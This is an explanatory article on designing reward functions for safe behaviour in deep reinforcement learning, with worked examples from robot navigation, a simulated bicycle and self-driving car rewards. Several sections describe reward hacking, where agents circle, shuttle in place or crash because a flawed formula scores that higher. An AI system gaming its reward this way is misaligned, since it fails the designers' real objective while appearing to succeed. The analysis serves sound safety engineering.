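# Reward functions for safe behaviour in deep reinforcement learning

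## How a reward takes the place of a label

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It then repeats the process from the new situation. Over thousands or millions of steps, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the adjustable part is a neural network, a large formula whose numerical weights the algorithm changes a little at a time. Engineers use this method when a behaviour is easier to score than to program, such as steering a small robot around furniture or merging a car into dense traffic.

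The term "reinforcement" comes from the psychology of animal learning. Barto and Dietterich explain in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that in that field it means an event that makes a response more likely to recur in the same situation. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press it more often. A robot receives a number instead of food. The formula that produces this number is the reward function, and somebody has to write it. In the plain form of reinforcement learning, this function is the only way designers can tell the agent what they want, including that it should not hit anyone.

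The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. An episode is one attempt at the task from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over many episodes, because chance affects each one.

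Many systems also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ. This matters for safety because it also shrinks the penalties for later accidents. If an agent acts ten times a second, a crash ten seconds away is 100 steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for that crash keeps 37% of its size. With γ = 0.9, it keeps less than a hundredth of one percent, so it has practically no effect.

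### The two updates

The more familiar kind of machine learning is supervised learning, where every training input comes with the right answer, its label. An engineer could train a steering network this way by recording a careful human driver and storing, for each camera image s, the steering action a* that the driver chose. Each training step then moves the network's weights θ in the direction that makes the labelled action more probable:

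change in θ ∝ ∇ log π(a*|s)

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the quantity after it rises fastest, and ∝ means "proportional to". The logarithm is convenient because it turns a product of probabilities over many examples into a sum without changing where the maximum is.

Now take the human driver away. The network still produces a probability for each steering action, but nobody knows a*. A policy gradient, the family of methods behind much of deep reinforcement learning, gets round this by letting the agent draw an action a from its own policy, carry it out and wait for the result:

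change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(a|s)

The action the agent took replaces the labelled action. The new factor A is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected from that situation. The update makes the action more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the method as "supervised learning where the 'labels' are the actions you took", with each one weighted by how well it went. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) shows that flipping the sign of the objective gives a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise, so software for supervised learning can be used here too.

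The oldest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE (Williams, 1992), uses the return G from each step onward as the weight. The agent plays out a whole episode, then the algorithm computes G for every step and adjusts the probability of each action accordingly. However, in a task where all returns are positive, every action the agent tries becomes more probable, and good actions only increase by a larger amount. Subtracting V(s), the expected return from that situation, gives the advantage A = G − V(s). Using A as the weight instead of G makes the updates much steadier.

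The subtraction does not bias the result, because the probabilities of all actions in a situation sum to 1 whatever the policy's weights are. The average of ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's own choices is therefore zero, and multiplying it by any number that depends only on s leaves it at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also points out that the formula does not require the algorithm to differentiate through the physics of the world. The algorithm only needs to run the policy and record the rewards, so the same method works for a real robot, a traffic simulator and a video game.

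The reward applies to a single step, while the value V(s) is a forecast of the return from state s. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) puts confusing the two first in its list of practical pitfalls. A robot backing out of a corner may lose a point at every step, yet its actions may still have positive advantages because the forecast return is much higher outside the corner.

### What the missing label costs

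A label gives the right action even when the network would have chosen something else. A reward grades the action taken without indicating what the agent should have done instead. Barto and Dietterich compare this to walking around with a mobile phone to find reception. The signal bars show how good the current spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk.

An agent has to try bad actions as well as good ones, because it can only learn which of two actions is better by trying both. An agent that starts with no knowledge therefore learns how bad a crash is by crashing, which is a good reason to train it in a simulator.

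The lack of a label also makes the updates less efficient. Osband (2026) observes in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that the standard update weights each action by its advantage alone, regardless of how improbable the action was. A single rare, bad action can distort the whole update, and across many situations, too much of the learning goes to those the policy already handles well. Osband instead scales each action's term in the update according to the product of its advantage and its improbability. For simple problems with a fixed set of options, Osband proves that this brings the expected update closer to the one supervised learning would make with the right answers. The method also beat the usual algorithms in tests on handwritten digits, sequence modelling and continuous control.

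A reward can also arrive long after the action that caused it. Suppose a robot hits a chair at step 40 because it turned too early at step 25. It receives a negative reward for the collision at step 40. The return from every earlier step includes that penalty, so the update discourages the early turn, but it also discourages the 24 actions before the turn, which did not cause the collision, and perhaps some sensible braking after it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Averaging over many episodes eventually solves it, because sensible braking also occurs in plenty of episodes that end well. A ten-minute drive at ten decisions a second contains 6,000 actions, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) notes that much of what makes a drive good or bad becomes known only at its end.

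A reward that arrives only at rare events is sparse. A dense reward arrives at nearly every step, which makes it easier to tell which actions led to it. Designers therefore often add reward shaping, which is extra reward meant to guide learning.

The most important difference for safety is that mistakes in a reward can do more damage than mistakes in labels. Human judges sometimes mislabel examples, but Barto and Dietterich explain that a supervised learner minimises its average error over a fixed distribution, so an error on a rare input has little effect. In reinforcement learning, the learner chooses which behaviours to try and searches for the one with the highest reward. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the other 99% outweigh them. But suppose a reward formula scores 99% of possible behaviours correctly and the remaining 1% far too high. If the agent finds one of those and it scores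 highest, training will settle on it despite the formula's accuracy elsewhere.

Random noise in a reward averages out much as it does in labels, and if every label for cyclists is wrong in the same way, a supervised network will learn that error. But reinforcement learning also steers toward behaviours with inflated scores, while supervised training does not steer toward the inputs with bad labels. A weak learner may never find these behaviours, so a flawed reward function can look fine until someone improves the algorithm or trains for longer.

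### From sensor to number

What reaches the learning algorithm as a reward usually started as a measurement. A small wheeled robot might carry a laser scanner that returns distances in many directions, a bumper switch, an accelerometer and a counter on its wheels. The designer first boils these readings down to features. The smallest laser distance shows how near the closest obstacle is. The bumper gives a 1 for contact and a 0 otherwise. Wheel counts give speed, and the change in acceleration from one reading to the next gives jerk, which is roughly what a passenger feels as roughness. Then each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the sum. An invented but ordinary example:

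reward = 2 × speed − 1 if the nearest obstacle is within 0.3 m − 0.1 × jerk − 50 if the bumper closes

At half a metre per second, with a wall 0.25 m away, a jerk of 2 and no contact, the reward is 1 − 1 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the bumper also registers contact, the reward is −50.2.

Designers have to choose how to define each term in such a sum. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the choices researchers have made for self-driving cars. The simplest collision term is a fixed penalty if the car hits something and zero otherwise. Its weakness is that a scrape at walking pace gets the same penalty as running over a pedestrian at speed. One alternative in their review sets the penalty at x × (speed² + 0.5). If speed is in metres per second, the penalty is half of x for a touch at standstill and about 100 times x for an impact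 at 10 m/s.

Neither version gives a signal until the car hits something, so a near miss scores the same as a wide berth. Some designers therefore penalise closeness, or a short time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car 20 m behind another and gaining at 10 m/s has a time to collision of two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues favour this measure over plain distance. Distance alone can mislead, since two cars in a slow queue may be a metre apart but in no danger because the gap is not closing. They recommend using a collision penalty and a continuous risk term together.

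A reward function combines all its features into one number. Knox and colleagues list some of what a driving reward might have to cover, including progress, collisions, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the effect on people outside it. The designer has to quantify each of these and then combine them, and the learner cannot recover the separate terms from the total. A reward of −1 may come from brushing a wall or from driving slowly on a clear road, and both affect the policy gradient in the same way. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes the alternative of a vector reward with one entry per aspect of the task, which is harder to design and needs more computation. A more limited version separates only the unsafe events, which go into a second signal called a cost.

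A reward also depends on where its measurements come from. A simulator holds the exact position and speed of every object, so a designer can compute the true distance to a pedestrian behind a van, or the damage from an impact. Abouelazm and colleagues note that some driving rewards do use collision damage, which is extremely difficult to calculate outside simulation. Onboard sensors supply much less information. For example, a bumper sensor that covers only the front of a robot misses every collision that happens in reverse, so the reward does not count those collisions.

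The reward and the policy can use different information. Only training needs the reward, so a designer can compute it from the simulator's exact state while the policy receives only laser readings, and then put the policy alone on the real machine. Continuing to learn there is harder, because the exact state is no longer available and the reward must be computed from sensor readings.

### Two paths to the same place

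A simple example shows how a penalty affects behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate reward design with a grid in which reaching the goal gives +10 and any other move gives −1. The example here is similar but adds a hazard. Arrival gives +10, every step gives −1, and there is no discounting. A short path takes 4 steps, but on 5% of attempts the agent crashes on the last step, which ends the episode with a collision penalty C and no arrival reward. A long path takes 8 steps and has no risk of a crash.

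The long path is worth 10 − 8 = 2. The short path is worth 0.95 × 10 − 4 − 0.05 × C = 5.5 − 0.05C.

| Collision penalty C | Value of short path | Value of long path | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2 | short |
| 30 | 4.0 | 2 | short |
| 70 | 2.0 | 2 | equal |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 | long |

If the crash penalty is below 70, the policy with the highest return takes the risk. With a penalty of 50, the trained agent would still crash once in twenty trips, though a designer might think that penalty was large enough because the reward for arriving is only 10.

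The threshold of 70 depends on how much each step subtracts from the reward. If each step subtracts 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 150. If each step subtracts 0.1, the long path scores higher even with a penalty of zero, because the lost arrival reward outweighs the detour's extra steps. Abouelazm and colleagues make the same criticism of hand-set collision penalties in driving, which are hard to interpret because their effect depends so heavily on the size of the other reward terms.

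Rarer crashes need larger penalties. If the crash probability is p, the threshold is 4/p − 10, which is 390 for one crash in a hundred and 3,990 for one in a thousand. Discounting also raises the threshold here, from 70 to about 121 with γ = 0.9, partly because the crash is a few steps away and partly because arrival by the long path is even further away.

Learning can still be difficult when the penalty is right. Suppose C is 100, which makes the long path better, and the agent currently takes each path half the time. Its expected return is 1.25. A short trip without a crash returns 6, an advantage of +4.75, so the update makes the short path more probable. A crash returns −104, an advantage of about −105. Over many short trips the average advantage is −0.75, which correctly makes the short path less probable. But about 60% of the time, ten short trips in a row will contain no crash, and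 an agent that updates on those ten will move toward the dangerous path. It needs a large number of trips for crashes to appear at close to their true rate.

### When the number measures the wrong thing

The true objective is what the designers want, even if nobody has written it as a formula. Suppose the robot's owner would gladly accept four extra steps to avoid one crash in twenty. A reward with C = 50 is then misspecified, because it ranks the two paths in the opposite order from the owner. The sensors work and the algorithm has found the best policy under this reward, so a better algorithm would only find the same policy sooner.

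Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something measurable that tends to go with it, called a proxy reward. Speed is a common proxy for progress. The two usually go together in ordinary driving, but the speed term in the wheeled robot's reward above has the same value when the robot drives in circles. Abouelazm and colleagues find the same weakness in driving rewards, where an agent can collect reward for distance or speed while heading away from its destination. Knox and colleagues connect such cases to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They distinguish these proxies from goals that people really want, such as saving fuel. Saving fuel can also conflict with safety, since accelerating may be the way out of a collision, but with the right weights the agent can balance the two sensibly. There is no such assurance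 for a proxy that nobody wants for its own sake.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high reward while failing the true objective. The robot that circles at full speed and never arrives is an example. The word "hacking" does not imply intent here, since the updates made circling more probable because it scored well. Abouelazm and colleagues take another example from Knox's work, in which an obstacle blocks the road. A human driver waits, but an agent that loses reward for every step without progress may do better by driving into the obstacle. With the numbers from the two-path example and C = 70, an agent that waits a hundred steps for the road to clear loses at least 100 and ends with a return of −90 or worse even if it then arrives, while an agent that crashes at once gets −71.

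## A robot leaving a dead end by laser scanner

A car cannot move sideways or turn on the spot. A car-like robot in a narrow dead end therefore has to shuffle forward and back until it faces the gap, as a driver does to leave a tight parking space. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for this task in simulation. ("Nonholonomic" is the technical word for such limits on how a vehicle can move.)

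Their program makes each dead end by moving a virtual robot at random for 50 steps, then building walls around the ground it covered. It leaves an exit slightly wider than the robot in front of the robot's last position, so every dead end has at least one way out. The passages became narrower once the robot was reaching the goal in 60% of episodes. Training took about 30 hours on a laptop.

### What the robot observes and what it earns

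The robot carries a laser scanner that measures distances in every direction. Software caps the readings at a maximum range, handles beams that hit nothing, and reduces the scan to 40 numbers, one for each sector of the circle. The policy receives these and five others: the distance to the goal, the sine and cosine of the angle θ between the robot's heading and the goal, and the speed and turning rate it last commanded. Ten times a second, it outputs a speed between −1 (full reverse) and 1 (full ahead) and a steering angle.

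The reward at each step is:

reward = 500 if goal − 100 if collision − 500 if crash + |v| + |ω| + v cos θ

The robot reaches the goal when it comes within 0.2 m of the target without a collision. The reward uses the absolute value of the speed v, so reversing earns as much as driving forward. Turning also earns the same in either direction, with the turning rate ω measured in radians per second. Xiong and colleagues included these two terms to discourage the robot from freezing. The last term, v cos θ, is the part of the speed that points at the goal. At full speed it is 1 if the robot drives straight at the goal, 0 if it drives at right angles to the goal's direction, and −1 if it drives directly away. The term is also positive when the robot backs toward the goal, because v and cos θ are then both negative.

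Xiong and colleagues describe the events that subtract 100 as minor collisions but never define where a crash begins. Their test results contain several collisions per episode, so a collision evidently does not end the attempt. They say the penalties are large because a bump can trap the robot and, on a real machine, damage the sensors.

The policy receives the 40 laser values, but the reward formula does not use them. The scanner affects the reward only when its data are missing. The reward for that step is then zero, so that the robot does not learn anything false from a sensor fault. This default is reasonable but not quite neutral, because zero is less than a moving robot normally receives and much more than −100. If hitting a wall happened to interrupt the scanner, the penalty for that hit would disappear.

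### How well it escaped

Xiong and colleagues tested the trained policy on five random batches of 180 new dead ends, 900 trials in all. They compared it with three conventional methods. Hybrid A* searches a grid of positions and headings for a drivable path. TEB, part of a widely used robot navigation package, plans a route and keeps adjusting it around obstacles. Follow-the-Gap steers toward the widest opening that the laser detects, and in this test it also had a rule for reversing.

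| Method | Escaped | Collisions per episode | Steps per escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 71.85% | 5.14 | 67.9 |
| TEB | 37.33% | 8.22 | 320.6 |
| Follow-the-Gap | 25.73% | 12.03 | 99.6 |
| Hybrid A* | 7.20% | 1.30 | 24.5 |

The learned policy escaped almost twice as often as the next best method. Hybrid A* touched the walls less but rarely got out. The learned policy averaged about five collisions per episode, which is a lot for a reward whose penalties were supposed to make safety dominate. At 100 per collision, the penalties total 514, more than the reward for reaching the goal. Xiong and colleagues report that the policy failed in dead ends that need a long series of reversals and in very tight or irregular ones, where the scan looks nearly the same on both sides and the robot may commit to the wrong turn.

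### Could driving to and fro pay better?

|v| and |ω| reward any movement at all. A robot could collect both by moving 10 cm forward and 10 cm back along the same arc until time runs out. Xiong and colleagues argue that the penalties are far larger than anything the robot can gain from the motion terms. This is true of a single step, but an episode can last 500 steps.

The following calculation is this text's own, from settings in the paper. It takes the speed command as metres per second and ignores the small bonus that their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, adds for keeping actions varied. The steering angle is at most 0.645 radians and the wheelbase is 0.21 m, so at full speed the highest turning rate is

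|ω| = (1 / 0.21) × tan 0.645 ≈ 3.58 radians per second

A robot moving back and forth at full speed with the wheels fully turned earns 1 + 3.58 = 4.58 per step. The v cos θ term adds almost nothing, because the gains from moving forward and the losses from moving back cancel out. Most of the 4.58 comes from turning, partly because of the units chosen for ω. If ω were in degrees per second, the same turn would earn about 205.

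The table compares this endless shuttling with three escapes that each take 68 steps, the average for successful episodes. The escapes differ in how much the robot turns. In the last one, it drives toward the exit while swinging the steering from side to side, which keeps |ω| at its maximum and the heading within about 10 degrees of the goal. The robot does not collide with anything in any of the four cases.

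| Behaviour | Motion reward per step | Return, no discount | Return, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttling for all 500 steps | 4.58 | 2,291 | 455 |
| Escape, driving straight at the exit | 2.00 | 636 | 354 |
| Escape, wheels fully turned, v cos θ averaging zero | 4.58 | 812 | 482 |
| Escape, weaving toward the exit | 5.57 | 879 | 531 |

Without discounting, endless motion earns far more reward than escaping. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, which earns more depends on how the robot leaves. Shuttling back and forth earns about 100 points more than a straight escape of average length, and a straight escape earns more than shuttling only if it takes 17 steps or fewer. An escape with a lot of turning earns more than shuttling, and real escapes from tight spaces involve a lot of turning. But the margin is at most about 76 points, and one collision halfway through the escape subtracts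 about 72 after discounting. With two collisions, even the best escape earns less than shuttling.

So the loophole exists, but the discount factor γ makes it slightly better for a robot already at the exit to leave. Each step of delay reduces the 500 points for the goal by 1%, or 5 points, while another step of shuttling earns 4.58. If γ were 0.995, a step of delay would reduce the goal reward by only 2.5 points, and the robot would do better to keep shuttling.

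The trained robot usually left the dead end anyway. Training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, which may have helped here. The 28% of trials that failed are less clear, because the three published measures do not distinguish robots that moved about until time ran out from robots that got stuck.

### A bicycle that went in circles

The motion terms in this formula are reward shaping. If the robot were rewarded only for reaching the goal, it might move at random in a narrow pocket for many episodes without reaching the exit, and until it did, the algorithm would have no signal showing which movements were useful. Knox and colleagues also found shaping in published rewards for self-driving cars, where it can open similar loopholes.

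The best-known case of shaping gone wrong involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent first to balance and then to ride to a goal. The reward for balancing was sparse, given in Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* as −1 when the bicycle fell and 0 at every other step. The agent received the angle of the handlebars, the lean of the bicycle and how fast each was changing. It chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Randløv's 1998 Danish magazine article, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that the longest of one agent's first 151 rides was seven metres. Agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

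Riding to a goal was harder, because an agent that can barely balance will almost never reach a distant point by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

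On a circle with a radius of 30 m, the bicycle gets 60 m closer to a distant goal on one half of each lap and 60 m further away on the other. The agent was rewarded for getting closer but not penalised for moving away, so it could keep collecting reward by circling for as long as it stayed upright. At 2.8 m/s, the speed implied by Randløv's balancing test, each lap takes 67 seconds.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a 20 × 20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The shaping gave it a point for every move right or down, with no penalty for moves left or up. Over 50 runs of 100 episodes, the agent did worse than one without shaping, and it became worse at reaching the goal as training went on because it learned to keep collecting points by going round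 in a loop.

### Shaping that cancels out

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for riding away as much as it earns for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule and proved that it works. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of how good it is to be there. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal. Each move from a state s to the next state s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

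F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor as in the task. Moving to a better state earns extra reward, and going back loses it again.

To find the effect on the return, add up the extra reward over three steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplied out, the first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends are left:

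γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because the middle folds away. Over an episode of T steps with an original return of G, the shaped return is

G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has no influence over where it starts, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. The other term depends on where the episode ends, which the policy does influence. Requiring every terminal state to have a potential of zero removes this term, leaving a shaped return of G − Φ(s₀). The same amount is subtracted from every policy's return, so the order of the policies does not change. In a task that never ends, the term vanishes without this condition if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, because γᵀ shrinks toward zero.

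The result holds for any Φ, even a bad guess. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model supply the potentials. If the potentials are wrong about which states are close to the goal, learning may be slower, but the best policy does not change. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. With this potential, a single step would show whether the agent had made a mistake, but a designer who already knew these values would have little need to train the agent.

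Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of extra reward for moves between states will change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows nothing about how the task works must therefore use this form to be sure of leaving the best policy unchanged. The bicycle's one-sided reward does not have this form, and neither do the |v| and |ω| terms in the dead-end formula. A robot that moves forward and then back to where it began collects about 9 points for the trip.

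The v cos θ term comes much closer to following the rule. Speed toward the goal multiplied by the length of a step is the distance gained. Steps last a tenth of a second, so the term equals about ten times that distance in metres, and a potential of −10 × distance to the goal would produce nearly the same reward. Xiong and colleagues could have kept this term and dropped the other two, but they would have needed another way to stop the robot from freezing. Subtracting a point per step would work, but 500 steps of waiting would then lose as many points as a crash, and a robot that could not find the exit might score higher by crashing early.

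*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "loops earn nothing" is too strong a summary of the theorem, since single moves in a loop can earn positive shaping reward. With discounting, even standing still can. If γ = 0.99, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −2 receives 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards over an infinite horizon is 2, which is the −Φ(s₀) that every other policy also receives from that start.

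### A clearance term, with numbers

The same method works for distance to obstacles. For example, the dead-end robot could have a potential of 10 for each metre between it and the nearest wall, up to a maximum of 10, with γ still at 0.99. Its potential would then be 5 at 0.5 m from the wall and 4 at 0.4 m.

- Moving 10 cm closer earns 0.99 × 4 − 5 = −1.04.
- Moving 10 cm back earns 0.99 × 5 − 4 = +0.95.

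The robot learns immediately, without hitting anything, that its first move was in a risky direction. If it keeps moving in and out, it loses a little reward on each round trip. With a one-sided term that gives 10 points per metre for moving away from a wall and no penalty for approaching it, the robot would earn a point per round trip, or 250 over an episode, by repeatedly approaching the wall and backing off.

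The potential has to be zero at the goal, which is a terminal state. Suppose the robot is 0.8 m from the nearest wall just before it reaches the goal, where its potential is 8. The last move then earns 0 − 8 = −8 in shaping. This only takes back credit that the robot received earlier or started with, rather than punishing it for arriving.

Skipping this step leaves a bonus for finishing in an open space. Without discounting, a robot that stops in a gap with 5 cm of clearance keeps 0.5 points, and one that runs out of time in the middle of a wide area keeps 10. These bonuses are small compared with the 500 points for reaching the goal. But if the potential were 1,000 per metre, the robots would keep 50 and 1,000 points, and the one that never left the dead end would score higher. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this error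 is easy to make in practice because nearly all training uses episodes of limited length.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that when the only reward is for reaching the goal, setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode gives all failed attempts the same return. An episode that ended one step from the exit then scores no better than one that went nowhere. The paper therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the simple guarantee that zero potentials provide.

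### An unsafe reward stays unsafe

By the theorem, adding a potential doesn't change which policy is best, even if that policy is unsafe. In the two-path example from the previous section, a collision penalty of 50 made the risky short path worth 3 and the safe long path worth 2. If a designer notices the crashes and adds a clearance potential with a value of 5 at the start, the short path becomes worth −2 and the long path −3. The short path still leads by one point, so a fully trained agent will still crash once in twenty trips. A different potential would give the same result, because both paths start in the same place.

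Potential-based shaping is therefore the wrong tool for a designer who wants the robot to keep its distance from people. If distance matters for its own sake, the reward must be able to change which policy is best, so the clearance term belongs in the main reward, with a weight that the designer has to justify. Shaping is useful for hints, such as the direction of the exit, that should not affect what the robot does once it has learned the task.

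The theorem compares the returns of policies but does not predict which policy training will find. A learning algorithm with limited time may stop at a poor one. Two rewards with the same best policy can lead the same algorithm to quite different behaviour. This is why designers use shaping, but it also means that a reward can rank policies correctly and still fail in training.

### A penalty too large to learn from

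A high enough collision penalty would have fixed the two-path example, so it may seem safest to make the penalty enormous. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested what happens to a simulated robot arm. The arm has to press a button set in a box. It may use any part of its body to press, but it loses reward if it touches the box anywhere else. The normal reward at each step is:

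reward = 0.001 × touch + 2.5 × press − 0.2 × collision

Here "touch" rises toward 1 as some part of the arm gets closer to the button, "press" is how far the button has gone down, and "collision" rises from 0 toward 1 with the force of the hardest unwanted contact. An arm that hovered beside the button for all 200 steps of an episode could earn at most 0.2 from the touch term, so nearly all the available reward comes from pressing.

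Braun and colleagues mainly wanted each training run to produce five policies that pressed the button in different ways. Their baseline, an existing method called Domino, rewards policies for differing from one another while requiring each to stay reasonably good at the task. With the normal penalty, Domino learned to press the button, but all five policies often used the same part of the arm.

Then they raised the collision penalty considerably (they do not say by how much) and trained again. The baseline's policies stopped interacting with the button at all. This kept the arm from colliding with anything but also from doing its task, and the final returns were close to zero.

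The baseline seems to have hovered because it had not found a better policy, not because the new penalty had made avoidance the best one. Braun and colleagues trained their own method on the same raised penalty. This method first searches over whole arm movements, described as smooth curves, and keeps the ones that score well, then trains the policies partly on those movements. Its return also fell but stayed much higher than the baseline's, and all of its policies pressed the button. Pressing therefore still earned more than hovering.

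As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose a successful press earns a reward of 5, a failed attempt hits the box and brings a penalty of 10, and staying away earns nothing. A beginner who succeeds once in ten attempts averages 0.5 − 9 = −8.5 per attempt, so training makes it less likely to try. An expert who succeeds nine times in ten averages 4.5 − 1 = +3.5. Pressing is the better policy, but the beginner gives up long before it becomes an expert. With the other figures unchanged, any penalty between about 0.56 and 45 has this effect. Below that range the beginner keeps trying, and above it even the expert should stay away.

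The penalty must therefore be large enough that the best policy is safe, but small enough that the agent keeps exploring despite its many early mistakes. These requirements may conflict. This also explains why Xiong and colleagues included |v| and |ω| in their formula. With a 100-point penalty for each collision in a narrow space, a robot without some reward for moving could easily learn to stand still.

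How an agent explores matters as much as the size of the penalty. Braun and colleagues tried another baseline that explores by adding random noise to the neural network's weights. Even with the normal penalty, it hit the box so often during training that its final policies tended to leave the button alone. In a separate task, where the arm had to move a rod through a maze of six posts, the formula subtracted 100 for a collision, but the researchers also limited the reward for any single step to between −1 and 2. A step with a collision could therefore score at most 3 points below the best possible step. Most of the policies Domino learned still went around the posts instead of between them.

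## Nineteen reward functions for self-driving cars, tested

A few lines of arithmetic showed that the dead-end robot could earn more reward by shuttling back and forth than by driving straight out. Knox and colleagues applied the same kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. They collected 19 papers on training driving policies by reinforcement learning and wrote eight checks for faults in a reward function. Most of the checks need only pen and paper. They published the audit as a preprint in 2021 and in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

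Thirteen of the papers come from leading robotics and machine learning conferences and journals, and were all that Knox and colleagues could find there when they began. The other six come from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. The researchers picked ten of the 19 for close study, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Papers seldom include all the details needed to calculate a return, so the researchers wrote to the teams for what was missing. They did not do this for the other nine because the first ten had shown such consistent patterns. The sample covers what good academic venues published up to about 2020, and companies' own systems may differ.

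### Rewards for driving style

The first check is for reward shaping that might change which policy is best. Knox and colleagues take their rule of thumb from two standard textbooks: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Arriving without a crash is an outcome. Keeping to the middle of the lane is usually a good way to achieve it, but not when the car needs to move over for a cyclist wobbling at the edge of the road.

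By this standard, they are confident that 13 of the 19 rewards contain shaping. They call two more arguable and find no shaping in the other four. The shaped rewards gave points for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and subtracted points for changing lanes or for not steering straight. Each of these can be bad advice in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a driver who is weaving.

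Shaping can be harmless if it follows a form like the potential-based one of Ng, Harada and Russell. But of the eight teams in the close study that used shaping, none separated the shaping rewards from the real objective or mentioned any guarantee that the shaping was harmless. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping. One of them, which trained cars for a racing game, reported that the cars stuck to the centre of the track, as the reward encouraged them to, and so missed the best racing line.

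### Crash halfway or stay parked

The second check compares two drives, because choosing the better one can be easy even when it is hard to say how many points each deserves. In one drive, a car does everything right until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, the car never leaves its parking space. Almost anybody would choose the parked car, so a reward function should give it the higher return.

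One of the rewards in the audit comes from Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, which introduced a free simulator of city driving that many later researchers have used. They trained an agent in it with this reward at each step:

reward = 1000 × (drop in distance to the goal, in km) + 0.05 × (rise in speed, in km/h) − 0.00002 × (rise in collision damage) − 2 × (rise in overlap with the pavement) − 2 × (rise in overlap with the opposite lane)

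Each metre of progress earns one point. Knox and colleagues suppose that, on a 1 km route, the car swerves fully into the opposite lane and crashes at 60 km/h.

| Term | Crash halfway | Stay parked |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 500 | 0 |
| Speed | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0 |
| Damage | −0.00002 × 1 | 0 |
| Pavement | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite lane | −2 | 0 |
| Return | 501 | 0 |

The crash wins by 501 points. A completed trip would return 1,003.

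Knox and colleagues assume that damage runs from 0 to 1, so a total wreck subtracts 0.00002. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues give that range only for the two overlap terms and give none for damage. CARLA's *Measurements* page defines the collision reading as accumulated impulse in kg·m/s, which for a car hitting a wall is roughly its mass times the speed it loses. By that measure, a 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 60 km/h and stops has an impulse of 25,000 kg·m/s, so the penalty is 0.5. This is 25,000 times the figure in the audit but still equals only half a metre of progress.

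The original experiment may have used yet another scale, because the simulator didn't switch to standard units until version 0.8.0. If the 2017 readings were in centimetres, the native unit of the simulator's game engine, the penalty would be 50 and the crash would return about 451. On any of these scales, the car earns more reward by driving and crashing than by staying parked.

Discounting does not change the order either. Knox and colleagues leave it out of their calculations, as is usual for a task with a definite end. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the CARLA paper's first author thought the team had probably used, and ten steps a second, the crash scores about 160 and the parked car still scores 0.

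Under this formula, the deterrent to crashing is that a collision ends the episode, so the car loses the 500 points it could have earned on the second half of the route. This gives an agent that can drive well a reason to avoid crashing, but an agent that can't drive well still has no reason to stay parked.

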